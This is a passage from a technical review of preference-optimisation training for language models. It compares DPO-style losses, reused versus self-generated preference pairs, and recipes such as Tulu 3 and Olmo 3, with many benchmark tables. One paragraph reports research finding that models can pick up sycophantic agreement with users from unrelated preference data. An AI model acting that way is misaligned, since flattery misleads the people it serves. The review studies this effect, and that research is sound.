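| HumanEval (writing code) | 57.93 → 70.68 | 72.66 → 84.54 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 54.95 → 45.05 | 59.22 → 59.56 |
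| HellaSwag (common sense) | 60.41 → 53.38 | 60.85 → 61.22 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 76.40 → 69.93 | 73.17 → 70.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 46.84 → 56.15 | 51.64 → 52.10 |

Both models gained about 12 points on what the dataset was designed to improve. The side effects differed, and not all of them harmed Llama, which also improved by nine points on TruthfulQA. The side effects may have differed because the same settings moved Llama further from its starting point than they moved Qwen. A KL divergence would help to check this, but the published results don't include one.

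Off-policy mismatch could explain Llama's losses on ARC-Challenge if the programs were less probable under Llama, but base models can also differ in how easily they forget. Meng and colleagues saw this when they trained two models with SimPO, each on its own responses, so that the pairs were on-policy. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K school maths fell from 78.5 to 57.4 at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but only to 77.0 at half that rate. Gemma-2-9B-it stayed within a point of its starting score of 87.4 at every rate they tried, including $10^{-6}$. A lower learning rate might therefore have reduced Llama's ARC-Challenge losses, even with the same pairs.

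Djuhera and colleagues then repeated the comparison on six more models, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had fine-tuned them on other data. TuluDPO again had the highest average of the five datasets on every model, so it led on all eight models tested. This is good evidence that a large and varied dataset can keep its lead across base models. The size of the gain varied more, from 1.3 points on SmolLM-2-1.7B to 4.3 on OLMo-2-1B. Those two runs used different learning rates, numbers of epochs and values of $\beta$, so the difference in gain can't be attributed to the models alone.

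The weaker datasets didn't always help. HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs slightly lowered the averages of SmolLM-3-3B and SmolLM-2-1.7B. ORPO and UltraFeedback can't be ranked reliably on the six additional models, because their averages are swapped between the paper's summary and its detailed results for at least five of them.

Among the additional models, Code-Preference-Pairs also lowered the ARC-Challenge scores of Apertus-8B, OLMo-2-7B, SmolLM-3, Instella-3B and SmolLM-2, by between 1.4 and 5.0 points. Llama's loss was unusually large, but most of the other models also lost points, so testing the dataset only on Qwen would have missed a common side effect.

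Another result suggests that part of a dataset's quality doesn't depend on which model is trained on it. The researchers built UltraMix from the five datasets, selecting pairs by prompt quality, task type and whether a reward model agreed with the label. None of these criteria depends on the model to be trained. UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points, with 30% fewer pairs. The researchers had adjusted the mixture after seeing benchmark results for Llama and Qwen, so the results on the other six models are a fairer test.

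None of these experiments trained a model on pairs of its own responses. TuluDPO was the best of five mostly off-policy options, but the results don't show how much each model would have gained from on-policy data.

### Nine losses on two bases

The same question arises for losses. A paper that introduces a new loss usually claims that it beats the alternatives, and a rerun on another base can confirm that ranking even if every score changes. The Base setups in the SimPO paper allow a direct check, because Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on the same released pairs with nine losses.

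| Loss | Mistral-Base | Llama-3-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 17.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 12.2 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 10.8 |

All nine losses improved both models. The rank correlation between the two models' orderings by length-controlled win rate is about 0.83, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. SimPO came first on both models, and DPO and R-DPO (a variant that discourages long answers) took the next two places. ORPO fell from fourth to seventh, but on Llama-3 it was within 0.2 points of the losses ranked just above and below it. The paper's detailed results give different Llama-3 scores for RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, and the correlation with those scores is 0.77.

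The size of the gains differed more between the models than the order of the losses did. With the same pairs, DPO added 6.7 points to Mistral and 12.0 to Llama-3. Eight of the nine losses produced larger gains on Llama-3, which suggests that this checkpoint responded better to UltraFeedback in general.

The order is also less stable on other benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two bases is 0.68 on Arena-Hard and 0.40 on GSM8K. KTO, a loss that doesn't need paired responses, raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 28.1 to 38.5 but lowered Llama-3's from 46.3 to 39.0. A rerun could therefore reproduce a chat result but reverse a maths result, even when both results come from the same trained models.

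For the Instruct setups, Meng and colleagues regenerated the pairs to reduce the distribution shift between the companies' instruction-tuned models and the preference data. They did not test the released pairs on those models, so their results can't show whether this was necessary. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained three times as much from its own pairs as from off-policy pairs, which supports regenerating the pairs for that model.

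SimPO, DPO and R-DPO also took the top three places in both Instruct setups. The rank correlation between the Base and Instruct setups is 0.81 for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama-3, even though the checkpoint, the source of the pairs and the judge all changed. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only nine losses, but they provide no evidence that reusing old pairs on a new base changes the ranking more than regenerating the pairs does.

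Some finer comparisons did depend on the pairs. When Meng and colleagues added SimPO's length normalisation to DPO, the win rate rose from 15.1 to 21.0 in the Mistral-Base setup but fell from 26.8 to 21.7 in Mistral-Instruct. They attribute this to UltraFeedback's chosen responses being longer than its rejected ones, which was not true of the pairs Mistral-Instruct wrote. A change to the loss can therefore work by correcting a bias in one dataset, and that bias may be absent when the method is rerun on different pairs.

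In these experiments, the researchers searched for the best learning rate and loss-specific settings for each method instead of using fixed values, and they used different sampling temperatures for Mistral and Llama-3 at test time. The correlations therefore apply to a rerun that includes a new search. Someone who copies the published settings to a third base model has less reason to expect the methods to rank in the same order.

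### One recipe, two groups and different gains

It is hard to tell whether a gain has shrunk on a new base if the original gain is uncertain. The experiments in Meng et al. and Sun et al. are similar enough to show how uncertain it can be. Both groups started from Mistral-7B fine-tuned on UltraChat and ran DPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback's responses.

| | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
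| Meng and colleagues | 8.4 | 15.1 | 6.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | 8.12 | 20.77 | 12.7 |

The gain nearly doubled even though the base, the SFT data and the responses were the same. The clearest difference is the judge. Meng and colleagues kept the released preferences, while Sun and colleagues relabelled the pairs with PairRM. The six-point difference is almost as large as the seven-point gap between Zephyr's own pairs and UltraFeedback's.

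The two groups also report different gains for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when it is trained on its own pairs. It gained 14.3 points in the SimPO paper's DPO run and 9.5 in Sun and colleagues' run. Both groups used PairRM as the judge, but Meng and colleagues kept the best and worst of five responses, whereas Sun and colleagues sampled only two. Taking the extremes of five gives a better chosen response and a clearer contrast. The advantage of on-policy pairs therefore depends partly on the number of responses sampled, which is unrelated to mismatch.

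Most of the scores come from single training runs. The one-point standard deviation on AlpacaEval 2 reflects the limited number of test prompts and doesn't include variation between training runs with different random seeds. Differences of one or two points between bases, including most of those among the small models, could disappear if the training were repeated.

Shared judges add a different kind of uncertainty. PairRM both labelled the training pairs and produced the boundary scores, so a bias in PairRM would affect both the training and the recommendation. GPT-4 Turbo provided a separate check on the final models, but it judged the chat results in both papers, and a bias towards some style would make the bases look more alike than they are. Most of the benchmarks used by Djuhera and colleagues avoid this problem because they have fixed answers, but they are less informative about open-ended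 writing.

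## What published training recipes do with other models' pairs

Many published recipes for open models train on pairs that other models wrote. A recipe is good evidence that one combination of checkpoint, pairs and settings worked, but much weaker evidence about why, because developers change several things at once and publish the combination that scored best. Tulu 3, for example, lists 14 candidate mixtures of preference data, with average scores from 60.5 to 62.3. Recipes also rarely include the run needed to measure how much the mismatch hurts performance, in which the same checkpoint trains on its own pairs under the same judge.

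### Zephyr and UltraFeedback

*Zephyr* (2023) helped make it normal to reuse other models' pairs. Its developers ran DPO on UltraFeedback from their Mistral-7B SFT checkpoint, without sampling anything from the model they were training. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to two-turn questions, the resulting model outscored Llama-2-Chat-70B, which is ten times its size. The result depended little on training length, as MT-Bench scores stayed between about 7.0 and 7.3 out of 10 when the developers varied the number of SFT and DPO epochs.

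The *Zephyr* paper describes the method as distillation from a larger language model into a smaller one. On this view, off-policy pairs are an advantage because they contain responses that Mistral would seldom have written. The recipe includes no run on Mistral's own pairs to test this. Sun and colleagues later did such a run, and their Zephyr checkpoint gained more from UltraFeedback than from its own samples, at least in the first round.

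### Tulu 3 and the model's own responses

Tulu 3 is the best-known recipe in favour of adding the model's own responses. Its developers took prompts from their SFT data and built three sets of pairs:

- Other models wrote both responses.
- The 8B SFT checkpoint wrote one response and another model wrote the other.
- The third set combined the first two, balanced so that each model contributed equally.

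The Allen Institute for AI's announcement, *Tülu 3* (2024), reports that including the checkpoint's responses gave a better overall score than using the completely off-policy set. None of the three sets used the checkpoint for both responses in a pair, so the comparison is between some on-policy data and none.

Adding the checkpoint to the pool also changed the quality of the responses. The other models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which would usually beat an 8B SFT model. The checkpoint's responses would therefore mostly end up as the rejected ones and widen the quality gap within each pair. Some of the benefit could come from having any weak model in the pool, but Pan and colleagues' results with on-policy rejected responses from the same checkpoint are evidence that this isn't the full explanation.

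Companies with closed models also have a legal reason to use their own models' responses. The Interconnects blog's post on the release, also titled *Tülu 3*, says these companies rely heavily on such completions partly because GPT-4's terms of service forbid distilling from it. The post adds that the practice has repeatedly proved effective. But its popularity is poor evidence that it works, because some developers would have adopted it for legal reasons anyway.

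Post-training in several rounds, for which Ai2 cites Meta's Llama 3.1 report, makes the distinction between reused and fresh pairs less clear. A developer can collect new pairs from the latest checkpoint in each round, but pairs from earlier rounds are by then off-policy for that checkpoint, even though the developer's own models generated them.

### Learning from a gap between two weak models

The strongest counterexample to Tulu 3's advice comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which starts from a Tulu 3 checkpoint. The paper proposes that the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair can improve a model even when neither response is better than what the model already writes.

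A toy experiment shows how this can happen. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers with three headings, and the average fell to 4.4, as expected from imitation. They then ran DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two. The average rose to 81.1, as the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the pairs, the average fell to 1.1. In both cases, DPO moved the average in the preferred direction and beyond the two or three headings in the pairs.

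One realistic test used Tulu 3's SFT checkpoint and its 271,000 preference prompts but replaced all the responses. A small model wrote every chosen response, and a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response. No judge compared them. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint) | | 57.2 |
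| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tulu 3's released pairs | Many models | 63.0 |

Training on the Qwen 3B pairs, which are entirely off-policy, worked as well as training on the released pairs, a few of which the checkpoint had helped to generate. About a third of the 6.2-point gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, but maths and truthfulness also improved by more than ten points each. Using the "larger model wins" rule instead of a judge made little difference. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave a score of 62.9.

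Geng and colleagues then built a dataset from each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. The trained models' scores rose with the average gap between chosen and rejected responses until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training made the checkpoint worse on two datasets, in which the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. In both runs, the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that training had made good behaviour less likely, because even the rejected responses were much better than the checkpoint's. The similarity account of displacement would also fit, since two large models from one family probably write similarly.

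The recipe also improved another base model, the OLMo-2-7B SFT checkpoint. After training on pairs generated by the same two Qwen models from OLMo 2's preference prompts, it scored 55.0, up from 50.0, a slightly smaller gain than on Tulu 3. Training on the pairs Ai2 had made for it gave 54.8.

### Why a weaker teacher can help

The paper includes a proof for a much simpler case, logistic regression. A student classifier learns to prefer the labels of one teacher over those of a worse teacher. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities between the perfect classifier's parameters and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. If the problem has enough dimensions and training stops in time, the student improves with high probability when

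$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

The left side is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. On the right, $s$ measures how far the student's errors point in the same direction as the better teacher's errors minus the worse teacher's.

Suppose the teachers have similarities of 0.5 and 0.3, which correspond to accuracies of 67% and 60%. A student with 80% accuracy ($\alpha_0 = 0.8$) gets a signal of 0.072 and improves if $s$ is below 0.09. A student with 90% accuracy ($\alpha_0 = 0.95$) gets a signal of 0.02 and improves only if $s$ is below about 0.02. A stronger checkpoint therefore gains less from the same pair of teachers and is easier to harm.

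The proof relies on errors in many dimensions being nearly unrelated, which keeps $s$ close to zero. Language models learn from overlapping text and may well share errors. If they do, the condition implies that a student is worse off when its mistakes resemble the better teacher's. Off-policy mismatch would suggest the opposite, that a checkpoint benefits from resembling the model that wrote the chosen responses. A proof about a linear classifier can't show which effect is larger in a language model.

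### Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

Ai2 used the idea in its next family of open models. According to the *Olmo 3* (2025) report, the preference data for the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, used Qwen3 32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected on 200,000 prompts. Ai2 chose these two models partly because few open models wrote out their reasoning at the time, so a varied pool would have been hard to assemble.

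On a 7B development checkpoint, DPO with these pairs raised the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9, though the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. Further SFT of the same checkpoint on the chosen responses alone lowered the average to 64.5, with losses on every benchmark, even though Qwen3 32B, which wrote those responses, scores 83.2. The developers conjecture that Qwen's responses were weaker than the SFT data the checkpoint had already learned from, which came largely from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

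Olmo 3's DPO pairs come from other models, but its developers follow DPO with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own responses and a program or a judge scores them. The recipe therefore includes plenty of fresh samples, and the model doesn't have to learn everything from the DPO stage. In a separate comparison on the 7B model, DPO alone scored 72.7, reinforcement learning alone 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning 74.1.

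For the chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers compared several sources of pairs on one 7B SFT checkpoint. These are averages over nine benchmarks:

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| Pairs made for OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| New pool of models and a newer GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as rejected | 57.4 |
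| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Qwen pairs and GPT-judged pairs together | 60.4 |

The second row shows a rerun with an older model's released pairs, which added 3.6 points. Replacing them with responses from newer models gained nothing. The developers attribute this to the newer models all being good, which left too little contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Deliberately making the rejected responses worse then added 2.0 points.

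The last row supports mixing sources, but the gain is less broad than the average suggests. About two thirds of its lead over the Qwen pairs alone comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. No row consists of the checkpoint's own pairs, so it's unclear from the table whether those would have done better.

Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained on preference pairs from the same two models, using a variant of DPO called Anchored Preference Optimisation, according to BestHub's *Smol Training Playbook*. One version of that loss is meant for data whose chosen responses are far better than the checkpoint's own, so a rerun from a stronger checkpoint might need a different version. Weights & Biases reports that the SFT data also included text from Qwen3 32B. SmolLM3 had therefore already been trained to imitate the model that generated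 its chosen responses, which resembles the DPO paper's advice to fine-tune on the chosen responses first. The recipe shows that a second developer thought the design worth using, but this is weaker evidence than a measured gain from the pairs.

### What else comes with the pairs

Benchmarks don't detect some of what a model picks up from another model's text. In *Research in the Wild*, a set of slides on taking delta learning from research into Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) list responses such as "My name is ChatGPT" among the problems they met. Olmo 3's developers filtered the chosen responses for such text but left the rejected ones unfiltered.

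Length was another problem. In a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and models trained on such pairs became wordy. For chat prompts, the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some maths scores, but the 7B model was better after reinforcement learning.

Other models' pairs may also pass on less visible habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which includes a rerun of Olmo 3's released Instruct pairs on the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint, concludes that a model can pick up a tendency to agree with the user from pairs that aren't about agreement. A group that reruns a recipe and checks only the original report's benchmarks would not notice this.

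### When a single pair of writers fails

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026), Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues give the best evidence against relying on response pairs from only two models. They took the preference dataset for OLMo-2-1B, in which many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them, and trained six other models on it. These came from the Qwen, Gemma, Aya and Mistral families and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. All six improved on average. The team then kept the prompts but replaced the responses, using Qwen3 4B's as the preferred ones and Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected ones. Half the models got worse, and the rest stayed level or gained much less than they had from the original pairs.

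OLMo-2-1B's own SFT checkpoint gained 4.8 points across four benchmarks from the original dataset but lost 0.14 on average across the single-pair datasets, so prompts designed for another model don't explain this result either.

Curci and colleagues blame features that identify the writer. Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses uses some stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of them, and the other model uses it in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only that feature can then guess which response is the chosen one with accuracy

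$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the model that produces the chosen responses uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the model that produces the rejected ones uses them in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 70% of the time. More data doesn't help, because every pair comes from the same two models. When a judge selects the chosen response from a pool of several models' answers, the model that produced it varies from pair to pair, so the style differences tend to cancel out unless the better models also share a style.

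The data fit this account. Qwen3 4B's responses were longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while the chosen response was longer in only 55% of pairs in the original dataset. For two other pairs of models, a simple classifier given only formatting, not length, was tested on answers to school maths problems. It separated chosen from rejected answers well for one pair of models and perfectly for the other. During DPO, the trained models also learned to rank the single-pair data much more accurately than the judged data, but without the expected benchmark gains.

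Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic features and retrain, so their evidence for a causal link is indirect. They tested the link by drawing responses from nine models and ranking the models by benchmark scores, again with no judge. This raised the gain for Gemma-2-2B from 0.8 points with the average single pair to 2.0, and for Qwen2-1.5B from 0.6 to 1.5. It barely helped Qwen1.5-4B and did nothing for Mistral-7B. All four still gained much less than they did from the original dataset, which suggests that the judge contributes something a variety of models can't replace.

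### What the successful recipes share

The most obvious common feature is a clear gap in quality within each pair. It also has the best experimental support, from the 21 Qwen datasets and from the changes Olmo 3's developers made to their rejected responses. But the gap isn't enough by itself. Curci and colleagues tried pairs that preferred Qwen3 32B's responses over Qwen3 0.6B's, the same combination that added 5.7 points to the Olmo 3 Instruct checkpoint.

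Training length might explain the difference. Olmo 3's developers found that some scores peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then fell, so they tuned the size of the dataset. Curci and colleagues trained every model for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs, or 128,000 pairs in all. If a model learns the real difference in quality early and the writers' quirks later, stopping sooner would have helped. Nobody has tested this on Curci and colleagues' checkpoints.

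The effect of the starting checkpoint's earlier training is harder to assess. Zephyr had one short round of SFT and Olmo 3 Think was trained on more than two million SFT examples, yet both gained from other models' pairs. Many of the models that did badly with single-pair data were finished chat models, which might have had less to learn, but OLMo-2-1B's checkpoint had been through SFT only and did no better. Scores before DPO are also a poor guide to which SFT checkpoint to use. Geng and Lambert describe a case in which the weaker of two SFT checkpoints was far ahead after DPO.

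The source of the SFT data is most relevant to mismatch. GPT-4o wrote some of Tulu 3's SFT responses and was also in the pool that wrote its preference pairs. Olmo 3 Think learned from QwQ-32B before it trained on responses from Qwen3 32B, a model by the same developer, and SmolLM3 learned from Qwen3 32B itself. The chosen responses may therefore have been much closer to what these checkpoints would write than one would expect of another model's responses. This overlap isn't necessary for a gain, because the Tulu 3 checkpoint also gained from the responses of small Llama and Qwen models that had written none of the new synthetic responses in its SFT data, but it could still affect the size of the gain. One could test this by fine-tuning one base model twice on the same prompts, once with responses from the model that wrote the chosen side and once with responses of similar quality from an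 unrelated model, and then running DPO on both checkpoints with the same pairs.

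## Attempts to correct the mismatch

Developers who rerun a recipe can try to reduce the mismatch between their checkpoint and the released preference pairs. A better model would show that the mismatch was doing harm only if the correction changed nothing else, and in practice every correction changes something else too.

| Repair | Starting checkpoint | Responses | Labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
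| SFT on the chosen responses | Changed | Kept | Kept | Same formula, new reference |
| Sampling and labelling again | Kept | Replaced | Replaced | Kept |
| Reweighting the pairs | Kept | Kept | Kept | Changed |
| Continuing a stronger model's opening | Kept | Replaced | Replaced | Kept |
| Using another reference model | Kept | Kept | Kept | Same formula, new reference |

### Six settings in one experiment

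Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, tested the first two repairs together. Their method, QRPO, learns from a score for each response instead of from comparisons between responses. The score is the share of the reference model's samples that a reward model rates no higher than that response. To compare QRPO fairly with DPO and two other methods, they treated distribution shift as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

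The six settings combine two choices. The checkpoint either goes straight to preference training or first has one epoch of SFT on the chosen responses. The preference pairs are then the released ones, the best and worst of six new samples from the checkpoint, or two of those six samples picked at random.

Matrenok and colleagues call the released pairs "offline" and the new samples "off-policy", even though the checkpoint generated the new samples itself. They reserve "on-policy" for algorithms such as PPO that sample from the current model before each update. The table below lists the new samples as "own pairs".

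The results are for DPO on two datasets. In Magpie-Air, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote all the responses, and the reward model ArmoRM picked the best and worst of five. "Llama" is the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint and "Mistral" is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The scores are average ArmoRM rewards on test prompts, multiplied by 1,000.

| Training | Llama, Magpie-Air | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
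|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 151.9 | 159.8 | 129.3 | 134.9 |
| Released pairs | 190.3 | 178.3 | 145.2 | 138.1 |
| Own pairs, best and worst | 176.1 | 182.0 | 149.1 | 148.4 |
| Own pairs, random | 180.4 | 181.0 | 148.5 | 145.8 |
| SFT only | 164.9 | 163.3 | 121.9 | 125.8 |
| SFT, then released pairs | 194.3 | 190.1 | 144.3 | 141.7 |
| SFT, then own pairs, best and worst | 190.4 | 189.1 | 145.2 | 148.0 |
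| SFT, then own pairs, random | 190.7 | 188.3 | 143.6 | 145.4 |

### SFT on the chosen responses

On Magpie-Air, the extra SFT that the DPO paper recommends improved the runs on released pairs by 4.0 points for Llama and 11.8 for Mistral. But it also improved the runs on own pairs by 7.1 to 14.3 points, even though those had little mismatch to correct. The chosen responses came from a stronger model, so imitating them improved both checkpoints before DPO began. Xu and colleagues' safety experiment had the same problem.

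Mistral on UltraFeedback is a better test, because there the SFT lowered the checkpoint's reward from 134.9 to 125.8. DPO on the released pairs still ended 3.6 points higher with the SFT than without it, and tuning had selected the same learning rate and $\beta$ for both runs. A better starting model can't explain that gain, but a smaller mismatch could. The effect is modest compared with the 10.3 points gained by using Mistral's own pairs instead of the released ones, without any SFT. For Llama, the same treatment lowered the final score by 0.9. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of this size could be chance.

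### Sampling and labelling the responses again

On UltraFeedback, replacing the released responses with the best and worst of the checkpoint's own samples added 3.9 points for Llama and 10.3 for Mistral. The judge also changed, from GPT-4 to ArmoRM. ArmoRM scored the results too, so some of the gain may come from training the models to produce responses that ArmoRM rates highly.

Magpie-Air avoids this problem because ArmoRM also labelled its released pairs. On this dataset, the repair lowered Llama's score by 14.2 points and raised Mistral's by 3.7. The released pairs were of higher quality for both checkpoints, but the model that wrote them is more closely related to the Llama checkpoint, so the mismatch was probably larger for Mistral. The opposite results are consistent with both the quality of the pairs and their distance from the checkpoint mattering, but two checkpoints are too few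 to confirm this.

The best setting depended more on the dataset than on the training method. For each dataset, Matrenok and colleagues selected eight winners, one for each of four methods on each of two checkpoints. Seven of the eight winners on Magpie-Air used SFT followed by the released pairs, while seven of the eight on UltraFeedback used the checkpoint's own samples. One of those seven was the Llama model trained with DPO, which scored 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback's prompts but none of its responses.

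Changing the strength of the penalty, $\beta$, can also change whether the model's own samples or the released responses work better. Llama trained on Magpie-Air with QRPO did better with its own samples at $\beta = 0.1$ and with the released responses at $\beta = 0.003$, unless many extra samples were drawn to estimate the scores. A heavy penalty keeps the model close to what it already writes, where its own samples are most informative. A group that compares the two sources at only one value of $\beta$ could miss this.

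Random pairs sometimes work better than pairs made from the best and worst samples. For Llama on Magpie-Air, random pairs gave DPO a higher reward both without SFT (by 4.3 points) and with it (by 0.3). Best-and-worst pairs did better in the other six comparisons in the table, but after a correction for response length, random pairs also did better for Mistral on Magpie-Air. Matrenok and colleagues point out that this contradicts a common belief, but they don't explain it. One possible explanation is that the best and worst of six samples differ more in length and in other features that a reward model overrates.

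### Reweighting the released pairs

WPO, the method for which Zhou and colleagues designed the consistency weight, keeps the checkpoint, responses and labels, and changes only the loss. Its justification is a thought experiment:

1. Treat the released dataset as a lookup table that can label only the pairs it contains.
2. Sample a prompt from the dataset and two responses from the current model.
3. Keep the two responses if the table has a label for them, and otherwise throw them away.
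4. Repeat this forever, and run DPO on what remains.

Each released pair would then appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, so one can skip the sampling and multiply each pair's loss by that product. Whole-response probabilities are too small and variable for this, so WPO uses the consistency weight $w$ instead:

$$\ell_{\text{WPO}} = -\,w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

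The training code treats each preference pair's weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the model can't lower its loss just by making the pairs less probable.

The substitution makes the correction much weaker. Suppose both responses in one pair have a weight of 0.9 and both in another have 0.6, with 200 tokens in every response and the same adjustment for the model's confidence. WPO weights the first pair 2.25 times as heavily as the second. The thought experiment would weight it about $10^{70}$ times as heavily, which would leave almost nothing to train on. WPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that are more likely under the model, but it doesn't come close to simulating on-policy sampling. It also can't supply kinds of response that the dataset lacks.

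Zhou and colleagues compared the two losses on UltraFeedback's released pairs, using the same learning rate and $\beta$ for both and averaging over five training runs. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Checkpoint | Before training | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr's Mistral-7B SFT | 9.5 | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 28.2 | 33.8 |

WPO helped Llama-3 more, the checkpoint for which Sun and colleagues found the released pairs a poor substitute for its own. The adjustment for confidence also matters, since WPO scored only 22.0 on Mistral without it. The data stayed the same, so these results are fairly good evidence that unfamiliar pairs did harm.

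Besides favouring text the model is likely to produce, WPO's weights limit the squeezing effect, whoever wrote the rejected response. As DPO lowers that response's probability, its weight falls and the pair contributes less to the loss. Zhou and colleagues tried weighting each pair by only one of its responses. Using only the rejected response's weight worked about as well as full WPO, while using only the chosen response's weight did worse than plain DPO in most settings. They conclude that rejected responses should be on-policy and that chosen ones benefit less. The result is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that most of the gain comes from no longer pushing down text that is already improbable.

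An experiment in the InCo-DPO paper helps distinguish between the two readings. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it with DPO and with WPO on two sets of pairs that differed in how familiar they were to Gemma. WPO added 7.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the less familiar set, which had an average consistency weight of 0.68, but only 1.2 points for the other, which had an average of 0.90. Reweighting helped more where there was more mismatch, as expected if mismatch was part of the problem.

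WPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K school maths more than DPO did. The model scored 75.8 before training, 74.7 after DPO and 72.0 after WPO. With "hybrid" data, which adds a GPT-4 Turbo response to five samples from the checkpoint, it scored 75.1 after DPO and 66.7 after WPO. The hybrid data raised Mistral's AlpacaEval 2 score under DPO from 20.6 to 37.9, a much larger gain than reweighting gave. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the hybrid responses, labelled all of them and also judged the benchmark.

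The hybrid recipe also did not transfer reliably between base models. When Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the strong writer, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 36.1 with WPO on hybrid data, below the 48.1 it got from plain DPO on its own pairs. They suspect the model was forgetting earlier training. On Gemma, the same recipe did well, scoring 72.3 against 68.4.

### Continuing a stronger model's opening

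InCo-DPO replaces the responses with hybrids in which a stronger model writes the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens and the checkpoint writes the rest, at a sampling temperature of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.8. It does this five times for each prompt, and ArmoRM picks the best and worst results. Wang and colleagues expected a short opening to be enough because the reward for the first 100 tokens of a response correlates strongly (0.81) with the reward for the whole response. In their final DPO runs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct continued from 8-token openings and Gemma-2-9B-it from 4-token openings.

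| Trained model | Stronger writer | Stronger writer's pairs | Own pairs | Continued openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.9 | 48.1 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Qwen2.5-72B | 65.8 | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.9 | 68.4 | 70.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Athene-70B | 57.2 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Qwen2.5-72B | 50.7 | 50.4 | 56.1 |

The gain over the stronger writer's full pairs suggests that mismatch hurts. For Llama-3, continuing Qwen's openings instead of using Qwen's full responses brought the text closer to the model, raising the consistency weight from 0.60 to 0.89. The judge's average reward fell from 0.151 to 0.146, yet the score rose by 3.7 points. The Athene row also supports this, since Athene's full responses suited Gemma badly but Athene did little harm when it supplied only a few tokens. The gain over the checkpoint's own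 pairs is not evidence that mismatch hurts, because a borrowed opening raises the reward while making the text slightly less familiar to the model.

The more thorough search for InCo-DPO's training settings may account for part of its lead over pairs of the model's own samples. The lower temperature seems to matter less, since continued openings still scored 70.6 at 0.8, the temperature used for Gemma's own samples.

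Longer openings bring little further benefit. For Gemma, the reward rose quickly as openings lengthened to about 10 tokens, then rose slowly until about 50 and declined after that. The text became steadily less familiar as openings lengthened. AlpacaEval 2 scores were best with openings of 2 to 10 tokens.

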